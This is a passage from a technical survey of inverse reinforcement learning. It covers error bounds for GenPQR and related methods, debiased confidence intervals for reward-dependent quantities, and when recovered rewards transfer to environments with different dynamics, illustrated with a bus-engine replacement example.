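The guarantee requires the regression class to be close to Bellman complete. This means that if $q$ is in the class, the function that the next regression tries to fit is in it too. It is not enough that the class contains the true soft Q. With two actions and a soft Q that is linear in mileage, $\log\pi$ is a curved function of mileage, so a class of linear functions already fails in the first round. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ be the largest such misfit. If the two classes have complexities $d_{\mathcal U}$ (policies) and $d_{\mathcal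 F}$ (regression), the root-mean-square error after enough rounds is, up to logarithms, at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{CC'}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal F}}n}+\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathcal U}}{\pi_{\min}\,n}}\right).$$

The factor $1/\pi_{\min}$ in the last term comes from converting divergence into squared log-policy error. The lemma of Belomestny and colleagues covers the same conversion, so $\ell$ can replace $1/\pi_{\min}$. At $\pi_{\min}=0.001$, this makes the bound on the log-policy error about 15 times smaller.

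$C$ and $C'$ are the coverage constants from the paper's bound for known dynamics. $C$ compares the two policies' action probabilities, and $C'$ multiplies $C$ by two ratios of state frequencies. One ratio is large if the reference policy spends much time in states that are rare in the log. The other is large if the demonstrator reaches states where the reference policy spends almost no time in the long run.

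The superintendent's problem violates the last requirement for both natural reference actions. If he always keeps the engine, it eventually becomes worn and stays worn. If he always replaces it, it is always fresh after the first month. In each case one state has a long-run frequency of zero under the reference policy, so $C'$ is infinite. With a reference policy of keeping and replacing equally often, $C'$ is 9.

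This seems to be a defect of the proof, not the method. One can instead start from the demonstrator's state-action frequencies, follow the reference policy for any number of steps, and take the largest ratio of the resulting frequencies to the original ones. The paper already uses this constant for the regression errors, and the same argument works for the policy error. For the reference action "keep", the constant is about 4.2.

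The error of GenPQR shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when both classes have a fixed size and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0$. This is consistent with the lower bound above, because assuming that a class of fixed size contains the truth is much stronger than assuming smoothness. Under smoothness alone, the best class grows with the data, to about $N^{k/(2s+k)}$ parameters. For a million decisions and $s=2$, this is 100 parameters with two state variables and 100,000 with twenty. Setting $d_{\mathcal U}$ to 100,000 in the bound makes its square-root term 0.32, the same as before.

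### Methods that need a known reward for one action

GenPQR generalizes Deep PQR, the method of Geng and colleagues, which requires one action whose reward the analyst knows in every state. Deep PQR runs the repeated regression only on the steps where the demonstrator took this action, then fits another network to recover the reward. Geng and colleagues bound the mean absolute reward error by the sum of the policy error multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$, a term from the two networks, and a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

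The network part shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ if a measure of how hard the targets are to fit stays bounded, which amounts to assuming that the functions are simple. The theorem takes the largest error of $\log\hat\pi$ as given, but a finite dataset gives little control over that error in a continuous space. The theorem for GenPQR needs only an average error over the states in the dataset, which classification controls.

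Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use the same normalization but fit everything at once. Take $\lambda=1$, let $a^\circ$ be the action with known reward $g(x)$, and let $V_Q$ and $\pi_Q$ be the soft value and the softmax policy of a candidate $Q$. They minimize

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_Q(a|x)\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1\{a=a^\circ\}\big(g(x)+\gamma(PV_Q)(x,a)-Q(x,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

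The first term is smallest when $\pi_Q$ is the demonstrator's policy, which determines $Q$ only up to a function of the state. The second term is zero for only one such function. The minimizer is therefore the true soft Q in every state the demonstrator can reach, and this gives the reward. In principle, a soft-optimal demonstrator provides coverage automatically.

The second term again squares an expected next value. Kang and colleagues handle this with an inner maximization, so the algorithm alternates between improving an auxiliary function and improving $Q$. They prove that the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means the loss is steep wherever it is far above its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad solution. The statistical error in the parameters of $Q$ shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. The optimization error shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ gradient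 steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

Minimizing one fixed loss has an advantage over repeated regression, which can diverge even with infinite data and a function class that contains the true function. But the auxiliary function has to represent the expected next value for every candidate $Q$, so its class must still be fairly rich.

### Results in simulations and on airline data

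The experiments with GenPQR use a simulated environment from Geng and colleagues, with five continuous state variables, five actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and deterministic transitions. One action has a known reward of zero. Each trajectory has ten steps. In the first comparison, GenPQR and Deep PQR start from the same policy estimate, and the table gives the mean-square error of the reward, averaged over 100 runs.

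| Trajectories | Steps with the reference action | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has the largest advantage over Deep PQR when the reference action is rare, as expected, since its regression uses all the data. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, only about 800 steps contain the reference action. Deep PQR's error is then above 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5.

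GenPQR's error falls more slowly than the theory suggests. Increasing the data from 200 to 1,000 trajectories reduces it by only 16%, whereas a squared error proportional to $1/n$ would fall by 80%. One possible reason is the small number of regression rounds. The theorem has a term that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each round. After the eight rounds in the experiments, the combined factor is still $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, and it takes 44 rounds to fall below 0.01.

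The shared policy estimate is another possible reason. It comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against a network that is trained to distinguish the policy's decisions from the demonstrator's. In a separate test with 1,000 trajectories, replacing this estimate with one from a plain classifier reduced GenPQR's error from 0.63 to 0.37.

A further experiment with 20 actions adds a second sample that records states and noisy rewards but not actions. From this sample, the analyst can estimate the demonstrator's average reward in each state and use it as $g$, with the demonstrator's own policy as the reference, instead of relying on the zero-reward action. The normalization is then measured rather than set by convention. With 100 extra trajectories, the error is 0.45, no better than the 0.44 from the zero-reward action. With 5,000, it is 0.21. When the method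 is given the exact policy and average rewards and only has to run the regressions, the error is 0.10.

Kang and colleagues test their method on simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with a very large state space, and report that it matches or outperforms existing methods.

In all of these simulations, the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the normalization holds. Geng and colleagues also apply Deep PQR to real data on 11 airlines' decisions about whether to enter 1,770 city-to-city markets in the United States, assuming that staying out of a market earns zero. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involve Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible. The estimated reward also predicts entry decisions better than a linear model does.

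Neither result tests the assumption about staying out, because every reward in the class predicts the same decisions. When Geng and colleagues raise the number of competitors in each market from five to nine, the model predicts that most airlines enter less often but American Airlines enters more often. They suspect that a factor missing from the data distorts the estimate.

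## Confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward

With many state variables, estimating the whole reward function can take an impractical amount of data, but the answer to many practical questions is a single number. For example, the city might ask how much better replacing every worn engine is than never replacing any, judged by the superintendent's own reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate such numbers, with confidence intervals, without assuming a form for the reward. Under their conditions the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, faster than the errors that Belomestny and colleagues bound for the whole function.

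### Why the log-policy reward is enough

Over time, shaping terms cancel except for $f$ of the starting state, so for any policy $\mu$

$$\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(f(s_t)-\gamma f(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]=\mathbb E[f(s_0)].$$

Shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the change cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's. The true reward differs from the log-policy reward only by shaping, so the log-policy reward gives the true difference in value between two policies.

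The next table checks this with the three rewards from the toy problem, starting from a worn engine and leaving out the entropy bonus.

| Policy | $f$(worn) = 0 | $f$(worn) = −2 | $f$(worn) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every worn engine, keep every fresh one | −3.28 | −5.28 | −1.28 |
| Never replace | −6.93 | −8.93 | −4.93 |
| Difference | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |

The cancellation requires computing the values with the demonstrator's discount factor and transition law. If the city counted only this month's reward, the value of replacing a worn engine minus the value of keeping it would be 0, −1.80 or 1.80, depending on the column.

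From here on, $\lambda=1$. At another temperature, every value and interval is multiplied by $\lambda$.

### A worked example with 1,000 decisions

Suppose there is one state and $\gamma=0$, so only the current reward counts. The demonstrator keeps the engine with probability 0.9 and replaces it with probability 0.1. The log-policy rewards are $\log0.9=-0.105$ for keeping and $\log0.1=-2.303$ for replacing, so always keeping earns 2.197 more per decision than always replacing.

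The analyst doesn't know these probabilities, so they are estimated with a flexible model fitted to other data, which puts the probability of replacement at 0.12. Such errors are normal for flexible models, because they smooth over neighboring states to reduce noise. The resulting estimate is $\log(0.88/0.12)=1.992$, which is too low by 0.205. This is a first-order bias, meaning it is proportional to the error in the policy. If the policy error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, so does the bias, and the bias eventually becomes much larger than the standard error.

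Now suppose that the analyst has 1,000 new decisions, of which 100 are replacements. The model expected 120. To correct the estimate, the analyst averages $1/0.88$ for each decision to keep and $-1/0.12$ for each replacement:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.88}-\frac{0.1}{0.12}=0.189 .$$

Adding this to 1.992 gives 2.182, which is 0.015 too low. The remaining error is second-order. For the value of a single action, the error is $x-1-\log x$, where $x$ is the true probability divided by the estimated one. This is about $(x-1)^2/2$ when $x$ is near 1. If the model's estimate had been 0.11, the plug-in error would have been about half as large (0.107), but the corrected error would have been less than a third as large (0.004).

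The 1,000 averaged numbers have a standard deviation of 2.84, so the standard error is $2.84/\sqrt{1000}=0.090$ and the 95% interval runs from 2.01 to 2.36, which contains the true value. Skipping the correction and using the usual formula for the standard error, $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ with $p=0.12$, would give an interval from 1.80 to 2.18, which misses the true value.

With a single state, this correction is unnecessary because the observed frequencies are enough. If $\hat\pi$ equals the frequencies in the same 1,000 decisions, the correction is $0.9/0.9-0.1/0.1=0$, and the interval is the classical one, 1.99 to 2.40. But in a continuous state space, there are no such frequencies to use for each state.

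### Influence functions

The correction is an example of a general construction that uses the influence function. For each possible observation, this function gives the rate at which the target number changes with $\varepsilon$ when a small share $\varepsilon$ of that observation is mixed into the data distribution. In the example, the rate is $1/0.9=1.11$ for a decision to keep and $-1/0.1=-10$ for a replacement. One additional replacement in a log of 1,000 decisions therefore lowers the estimated difference by about 0.01.

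The influence function averages to zero over the true distribution. Its variance, divided by $n$, is the variance of the best possible estimate in large samples. Here the influence function's variance is 11.1, which gives a standard error of 0.105. If we compute the influence function with an estimated policy, its average over new data is generally not zero, and that average is roughly how far off the plug-in estimate is, to first order. Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues (2016) prove in *Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* that, for a very broad class of estimators, adding the influence of the first estimation step removes that step's first-order effect.

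With several states and $\gamma>0$, the transition probabilities matter too. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected total log-policy reward from taking action $a$ and then following $\mu$, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be its average over the actions of $\mu$. Let $w(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits that $\mu$ makes to state $s$, divided by the share of logged steps spent there. The one-step estimator of van der Laan and colleagues starts with the average of the estimated $V^\mu$ over starting states and adds the average over all logged steps of

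$$w(s)\Big(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a|s)}-1\Big)\;+\;w(s)\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a|s)}\Big(\log\hat\pi(a|s)+\gamma \hat V^\mu(s')-\hat q(s,a)\Big).$$

The term on the left corrects for errors in the policy, as in the one-state example. The term on the right corrects for errors in the dynamics. Its last bracket is the amount by which the next state turned out better than $\hat q$ predicted. If $\hat q$ is right, these differences average to zero. The same term appears in methods for evaluating policies when rewards are observed, so van der Laan and colleagues can reuse existing formulas for it. The policy term is specific to inverse reinforcement learning. The estimator doesn't need a model of the transition probabilities, because repeated regression on observed next states gives $\hat q$.

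In the toy problem, the policy term is far larger. With a steady log of 1,000 months, the standard error of the difference of 3.65 is about 0.64, so a typical interval runs from 2.4 to 4.9. Estimating the chance of wear contributes less than 1% of the variance. Most of it comes from estimating the choices for worn engines, because a policy that never replaces the engine collects the reward for keeping a worn engine every month, and the discount weights on those months sum to 10.

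### Sample splitting and the conditions for valid intervals

The correction must be computed on decisions that were not used to train the model. A flexible model fits its own training data too closely, so a correction computed on that data would underestimate the model's error. One solution is to divide the trajectories into five groups, train on four, compute the correction on the fifth, and rotate until each group has been held out once. All decisions from a trajectory must stay in the same group.

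With sample splitting, van der Laan and colleagues prove that the estimate has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and an approximately normal distribution, and that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The main conditions are on the errors of the estimated components. The error of $\log\hat\pi$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so that its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The error of $\hat q$, multiplied by the error of $w$ or of $\log\hat\pi$, also has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so a poor estimate of $w$ is acceptable if $\hat q$ is accurate enough.

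These conditions are much weaker than requiring a policy error of order $1/\sqrt n$, but they still rule out many problems. With $k$ state variables and an $s$-smooth soft Q, the error of the best policy estimate is of order $n^{-s/(2s+k)}$, which shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s>k/2$. If $s=2$, there can be at most three state variables. With twenty, soft Q would have to be more than 10-smooth, and real preferences are unlikely to be that smooth unless they have a simpler structure.

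Van der Laan and colleagues also assume that every action probability is above some positive constant and that the transition density is bounded away from zero, so any state can follow any other. The toy problem violates the second assumption, because a replaced engine is never worn the next month. Their own applications violate it too, because they include a state variable that counts the days of an illness. The assumption is probably stronger than necessary, since ordinary large-sample theory gives a valid interval without it in a finite table like the toy problem.

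### Rare actions and normalized rewards

The ratio $\mu(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ determines how much a rare action widens the interval. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time, and the analyst has 1,000 decisions in a single state with $\gamma=0$. The estimated value of always taking this action has a standard error of 0.31, because each of its roughly ten appearances gets a weight of 100. The estimated value of taking it 2% of the time has a standard error of 0.003. Policies close to the demonstrator's are therefore easy to evaluate even if some of their actions are rare. The normal approximation is also questionable when about ten observations each have a weight of 100, and the calculated interval is meaningless if the action never appears.

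With a normalization, the analyst can estimate the level of a policy's value as well as differences in value, and can use a discount factor other than the demonstrator's. But the reference policy $\nu$ enters the correction. At $\gamma=0$, the policy term $\mu/\pi-1$ becomes $(\mu-\nu)/\pi$, so if the reference action is rare, the interval is wide even for common actions. Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. After 1,000 decisions, the standard error of the first action's reward is 0.065 if the second action is the reference and 0.32 if the third is.

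For $\gamma>0$, the weights must account for the whole trajectory under the reference policy. Van der Laan and colleagues define them with an equation that balances visits to each state against the discounted visits that lead there, and they solve it numerically. The correction also gains another surprise term, for errors in the estimated value of the reference policy.

### Classical standard errors

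Economists had confidence intervals for rewards long before this work, but they assumed that the reward depends on a few parameters $\theta$. Rust's bus study estimates these parameters by maximum likelihood, solving the soft Bellman equation for each candidate $\theta$. The choice probabilities are smooth functions of $\theta$, so the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal, and the curvature of the likelihood gives its standard errors. The analyst can then use derivatives with respect to $\theta$ to compute a standard error for any number that depends smoothly on $\theta$, such as the difference in value between two policies.

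In the toy problem with two costs, this approach gives the same standard error of about 0.64, because two costs can reproduce any two replacement probabilities. If engines had ten stages of wear and the reward still had only two costs, maximum likelihood would combine evidence from all ten stages and give a narrower interval. That interval would be wrong if the two costs did not describe the superintendent's reward.

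Hotz and Miller's method avoids solving the Bellman equation repeatedly. If the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, soft Q equals $\theta$ times the expected discounted feature totals under the demonstrator's policy, plus a term for future entropy bonuses. The feature totals and the entropy term depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so the analyst can estimate them once from observed frequencies and then fit $\theta$ with an ordinary logit model. The resulting estimate of $\theta$ is less precise, because noise in the frequencies carries over to it.

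Aguirregabiria and Mira found in 2002 that using the same frequencies differently avoids this loss of precision. They use the frequencies to compute the soft value of the estimated policy, then choose $\theta$ so that one further softmax step fits the data. Since the demonstrator's policy maximizes the soft value, a small error in the policy changes that value only to second order. Noise in the frequencies therefore does not affect the precision of $\theta$ in large samples.

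An estimating equation that is insensitive to the first step in this way is called orthogonal. Later work constructs orthogonal equations for cases where the first step is a machine learning model. Chernozhukov and colleagues do this for models with a renewal choice, such as replacing an engine, after which the past no longer matters. *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice* (2018) drops the renewal requirement. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) avoids a model of the transitions by estimating future terms directly from observed next states. In its correction, each step's weight includes the discounted weight of the step before. Rawat and Rust note that this method is less precise than maximum likelihood if the analyst knows the parametric form of the transition law.

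### Do the intervals work in simulations?

Van der Laan and colleagues test their intervals on a simulated problem with two continuous state variables, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$. One target is the value of a fixed policy. The other is the value of the policy the demonstrator would adopt if one action were no longer available. That policy depends on the estimated reward and dynamics, so the correction needs an additional term. Each row of the table summarizes 300 runs.

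| Target | Transitions | Bias, plug-in | Bias, corrected | Standard deviation, corrected | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.080 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 97.0% |
| One action removed | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.067 | 90.0% |
| One action removed | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 0.045 | 91.3% |
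| One action removed | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.029 | 94.3% |

The correction barely changes the standard deviation, but it removes most of the bias at 10,000 transitions. With that many transitions, an interval of the usual width around the plug-in estimate would contain the true value only about 60% of the time for the fixed policy and 40% for the other target. In smaller samples, the corrected intervals are somewhat too narrow or off-center. With 300 runs, the coverage figures are uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points.

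The simulation does not test the claim that the policy may be learned slowly, because the analyst's logit model of the policy has exactly the right form, so its error shrinks at the fast parametric rate. The plug-in bias probably comes mostly from approximating $q$ with quadratic polynomials.

Chernozhukov and colleagues run a harder test in this respect, although their target is a parameter of the reward. In each of 10,000 simulations, they generate 1,000 decisions by one manager in a version of the bus problem and estimate the choice probabilities with several flexible methods. With kernel regression (a local average over similar states), 95% intervals for the coefficient on engine wear contain the true value 1% of the time without the correction and 95% of the time with it. With a logit model that drops unimportant terms, coverage rises from 74% to 93%. With random forests, coverage rises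 from 91% to 100%, so those corrected intervals are too wide.

### Two applications to survey data

Van der Laan and colleagues apply their method to 731 episodes of short illness among employed men in a 1987 survey. Each day, a man chooses whether to work and whether to see a physician. At a daily discount factor of 0.90, they estimate that preventing physician visits in the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251. In a second dataset, on 2,104 married couples, they estimate that removing the option of sterilization would change expected discounted births by −0.006, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006. Most couples who would have chosen sterilization would switch to temporary contraception.

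They also estimate that the restriction on physician visits would raise the men's value by 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455. This does not show that the men would be better off, because the value excludes the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust explain that in the discrete choice model this bonus equals the expected taste shock of the chosen action. A man who sees a physician on the first day may have a reason that is not in the survey, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of acting on it.

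In the one-state example, if the demonstrator could no longer replace engines, his average log-policy reward would rise from −0.325 to −0.105, but his value with the bonus included would fall from 0 to −0.105. A soft-optimal agent can never gain from losing an option if its value includes the bonus. The analyst can also estimate the difference with the bonus included, because the bonus depends only on the policies and the dynamics. That difference would be the better measure of welfare here.

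The difference in value between the unrestricted and restricted policies hardly depends on the assumed discount factor in the range that van der Laan and colleagues consider most plausible. It is 0.383 at 0.90, 0.379 at 0.95 and 0.409 at 0.99. The difference is also estimated more precisely than the value of either policy. At a discount factor of 0.95, if working without seeing a physician has reward zero, the intervals for the values of the unrestricted and restricted policies are about 0.58 and 0.57 wide. The interval for the difference is 0.19 wide because errors common to both policies cancel.

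The normalized rewards depend much more on the discount factor. The next table gives the reward, relative to working, for staying home without seeing a physician on the first day of an illness.

| Daily discount factor | Estimated reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 | −0.57 to −0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

A man usually goes to work at the start of an illness. This implies that he dislikes staying home if he cares only about today, but that he likes it if he also cares about the following days. Each confidence interval accounts for sampling error at one assumed discount factor, but not for the chance that the assumed factor is wrong.

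## Using the recovered reward under different dynamics

All members of a reward class predict the same behavior in the environment that produced the log, but not in other environments. Suppose the city buys engines that last twice as long, so a fresh engine the superintendent keeps is worn by next month with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. The three rewards that fit his old policy equally well now predict different behavior.

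| Reward | Replaces a fresh engine | Replaces a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| Old engines, all three rewards | 10% | 50% |
| New engines, $f$(worn) = 0 | 10% | 50% |
| New engines, $f$(worn) = −2 | 7% | 61% |
| New engines, $f$(worn) = 2 | 13% | 37% |

The log-policy reward ($f=0$) has soft value zero under every transition law, so training an agent on it in a new environment reproduces the old policy.

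For the other two rewards, let $P$ be the old transition law and $P'$ the new one. The old shaping term splits into two parts:

$$f-\gamma Pf=(f-\gamma P'f)+\gamma(P'-P)f .$$

The first part is shaping under the new law and has no effect there, but the second part usually does. The rewards with $f=-2$ and $f=2$ have class distance zero under the old law and 0.65 under the new one.

The same problem arises along directions where $H$ has small eigenvalues, because the reward estimated from the demonstrations has a large error there and the optimal policy in the new environment may depend heavily on those directions.

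### When two environments are enough

A second log from an environment with different dynamics can settle the choice of $f$, if both demonstrators have the same reward. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the matrices that turn a state function $f$ into its shaping term in each environment. They have one row per state-action pair and one column per state. Both logs have to give the same reward, so

$$\lambda\log\pi_1+A_1f_1=\lambda\log\pi_2+A_2f_2 .$$

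With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this is a system of $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix $[A_1\ A_2]$ has rank $2n-1$. Equivalently, constants are the only shaping terms common to both environments.

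The old and new engines pass this test because the rank is 3 with two states. If the superintendent replaces 61% of the worn engines of the new type, $f$ for a worn engine must be 2 lower than for a fresh one.

Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors. In that case, the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each other action's must form a matrix of rank $n-1$ when stacked vertically. The superintendent's environment satisfies this condition, but the analyst would also have to know both discount factors, and ten years of bus records were barely enough to distinguish one of them from zero.

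Some parts of a reward can't be recovered from any number of demonstrators. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. A demonstrator who likes sunny days makes the same choices as one who doesn't, in every climate, so their choices don't reveal this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state variable whose next value depends only on its current one.

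A reward that the demonstrations don't fully determine is often still good enough for a new environment. A reward that fits the first two environments is guaranteed to give the optimal policy in a third if and only if every shaping term common to both is also a shaping term in the third. Rolland and colleagues express this as a second rank condition and test it on a 400-state grid where random wind pushes the agent. Demonstrations under four wind distributions never determine the reward, but they are enough to train an optimal agent under a new wind distribution.

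Without such structure the rank condition is easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them satisfied it. But satisfying the condition is little guide to how much data the analyst needs. Suppose the first log is so long that the old policy is known exactly, and the true $f$(worn) is close to zero. The analyst then needs about 640 months of data from the new engines to estimate $f$(worn) with a standard error of 0.5. If the new engines wore out with probability 0.49 instead of 0.25, the rank would still be 3, but the same accuracy would take about 490,000 months.

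### A reward with the wrong sign

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, in which the recovered reward loses 4.81, relies on this gap. It has two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, and only state 1 is worth 1 per step. In the first environment, the next state is state 1 with probability 0.25, whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, this probability is 0.75, except that one action in state 0 lowers it by a small amount $\beta$.

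The rank condition holds for every $\beta>0$. But for $\beta=0.01$, the second demonstrator avoids the slightly worse action only 50.23% of the time. A demonstrator with the opposite reward, −1 for state 1, would avoid it 49.77% of the time. Telling these two demonstrators apart takes about 190,000 choices in state 0, by the same calculation as for the two nearly equal policies earlier. Under the opposite reward, the first demonstrator's regret is exactly zero and the second's is about 0.0001 in total.

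In the third environment, state 1 is permanent. From state 0, one action leads to state 1 and the other leads back to state 0. An agent with the true reward moves to state 1 with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent with the opposite reward tries to stay away and moves with probability 0.04. Starting from state 0, it collects 9.63 less than it could have. Starting from state 1 it loses nothing, since its actions no longer matter, and the average over the two starting states is 4.81. (The paper's formula for this environment has the wrong state in one place, and taken literally it would give a loss of about 1.14. The reported figures match the version described here.)

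The rank test is unreliable when the transition probabilities are estimated, because a tiny error can turn a matrix of low rank into one of full rank. Rolland and colleagues give a version that accounts for this error. If every estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one in spectral norm (the most that the difference can stretch a vector), the true stacked matrix passes when the second smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor. In the example with $\beta=0.01$ this singular value is about 0.0014, so $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0008. Even a conclusive test shows only that infinitely long logs would identify the reward.

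### Angles instead of ranks

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how much the two subspaces of shaping directions differ. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

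With two states, each environment has one line of shaping directions after the constants are removed, and the second principal angle is the angle between the two lines. This angle is about 9 degrees for the old and new engines, and about 0.4 degrees in the example with $\beta=0.01$.

If the recovered reward is within class distance $x$ of the true one in both environments, it lies in a strip around each of the two lines through the true reward. The strips overlap in a diamond, which is very long if the lines are nearly parallel. Its farthest corner is $x/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the true reward, where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle. The factor $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ is 1.4 for perpendicular lines, 13 for the engines and about 310 for the example.

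The first transfer theorem combines this geometry with the inequality between regret and squared class distance, whose constants were $\sigma$ and $\eta$. If both demonstrators have regret at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the recovered reward, an agent trained on it has regret at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

in any environment with the same states and actions. This requires every state to keep some minimum share of visits under any policy.

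The guarantee is informative in how it depends on the angle, but it is numerically very weak. For two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and a uniform starting state, the explicit constants make $\varepsilon$ more than $10^{18}$ times $\hat\varepsilon$, even if the environments are as different as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their constants are large and that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

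The second theorem covers a single demonstrator. Moving from one environment to another increases the class distance by at most $D\sin\theta_{\max}$, where $D$ is the largest Euclidean distance between two rewards the analyst considers possible and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle. A reward recovered from one environment therefore works in sufficiently similar ones. For the engines, $\sin\theta_{\max}$ is 0.155. Multiplying it by 4.21, the distance between the $f=2$ and $f=-2$ columns up to a constant, gives the class distance of 0.65 from above.

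Similar transition laws always have small principal angles, but the general bound on $\sin\theta_{\max}$ is loose. For the engines the bound is 3.2, which is useless because a sine is never more than 1, so it is better to compute the angles directly with a singular value decomposition.

The algorithm in the same paper minimizes the sum of the $K$ demonstrators' regrets to find a reward under which each has regret at most $\hat\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $K\log(nk/\delta)/\hat\varepsilon^2$ trajectories from each demonstrator, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and about $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ descent steps. Since $\hat\varepsilon$ has to shrink like $\theta_2^2$ for small angles, halving the angle multiplies the number of trajectories by 16. This factor is probably too pessimistic. In the example, the number of choices needed to find the sign grows like $1/\beta^2$,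 so halving the angle multiplies it by 4. The same two researchers later proved a faster rate for linear rewards, which would also give a factor of 4.

Tests of the algorithm used a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step with some probability. One demonstrator faced north wind and the other east wind. As the wind got stronger, the angle between the environments grew, and the recovered reward worked better under south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged actions.

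### Choosing where to observe the demonstrator

An analyst who can set up the environment should use this freedom. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose environments when the reward is linear in known features. The analyst has a finite set of environments with known transition probabilities, and in each of $n$ rounds picks one and observes $m$ trajectories of $T$ steps there.

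Each environment $P$ has its own information matrix $H_P$, and information adds up. After several rounds the total is $H_{\text{tot}}=\sum_iH_{P_i}$, with one term per round. The analyst fits the weights by minimizing the sum of the min-max losses, after removing from each round's data the directions that its environment cannot identify. Otherwise luck in the transitions would push the weights along those directions. With high probability, the error then satisfies

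$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top H_{\text{tot}}\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\ \le\ \frac{40\,d_\star}{m}\times\text{a logarithm},$$

where $d_\star$ is a version of the effective dimension. The possible weights form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions that the chosen environments have barely informed and short in the others.

The regret in environment $P$ is roughly half the squared error weighted by $H_P$. So the same matrix measures how much an environment reveals about a direction of the reward and how much an error in that direction costs there. Comparing it with the accumulated information gives

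$$g(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top H_P\,v}{v^\top H_{\text{tot}}\,v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one available environment can identify. The regret in $P$ is at most about $g(P)$ times the bound on the weighted error. The selection rule picks the environment with the largest $g(P)$. This is where the guarantee is worst, and observing the demonstrator there also improves it the most.

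Suppose nine of ten environments each give one unit of information per visit about the first of two weights, and the tenth gives one unit per visit about the second. Visiting them in turn for 100 rounds yields 90 units for the first weight and 10 for the second, so the largest $g$ is 1/10. Over the same 100 rounds, the selection rule alternates between the two kinds of environment and yields 50 units for each weight, so the largest $g$ is 1/50.

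The true weights determine $H_P$, so the rule has to use estimates, and early estimates may be poor. The proof therefore requires a warm-up in which the analyst visits all environments in turn. After that, if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and $m$ is not too large, the regret in every available environment is, up to logarithms, at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm},$$

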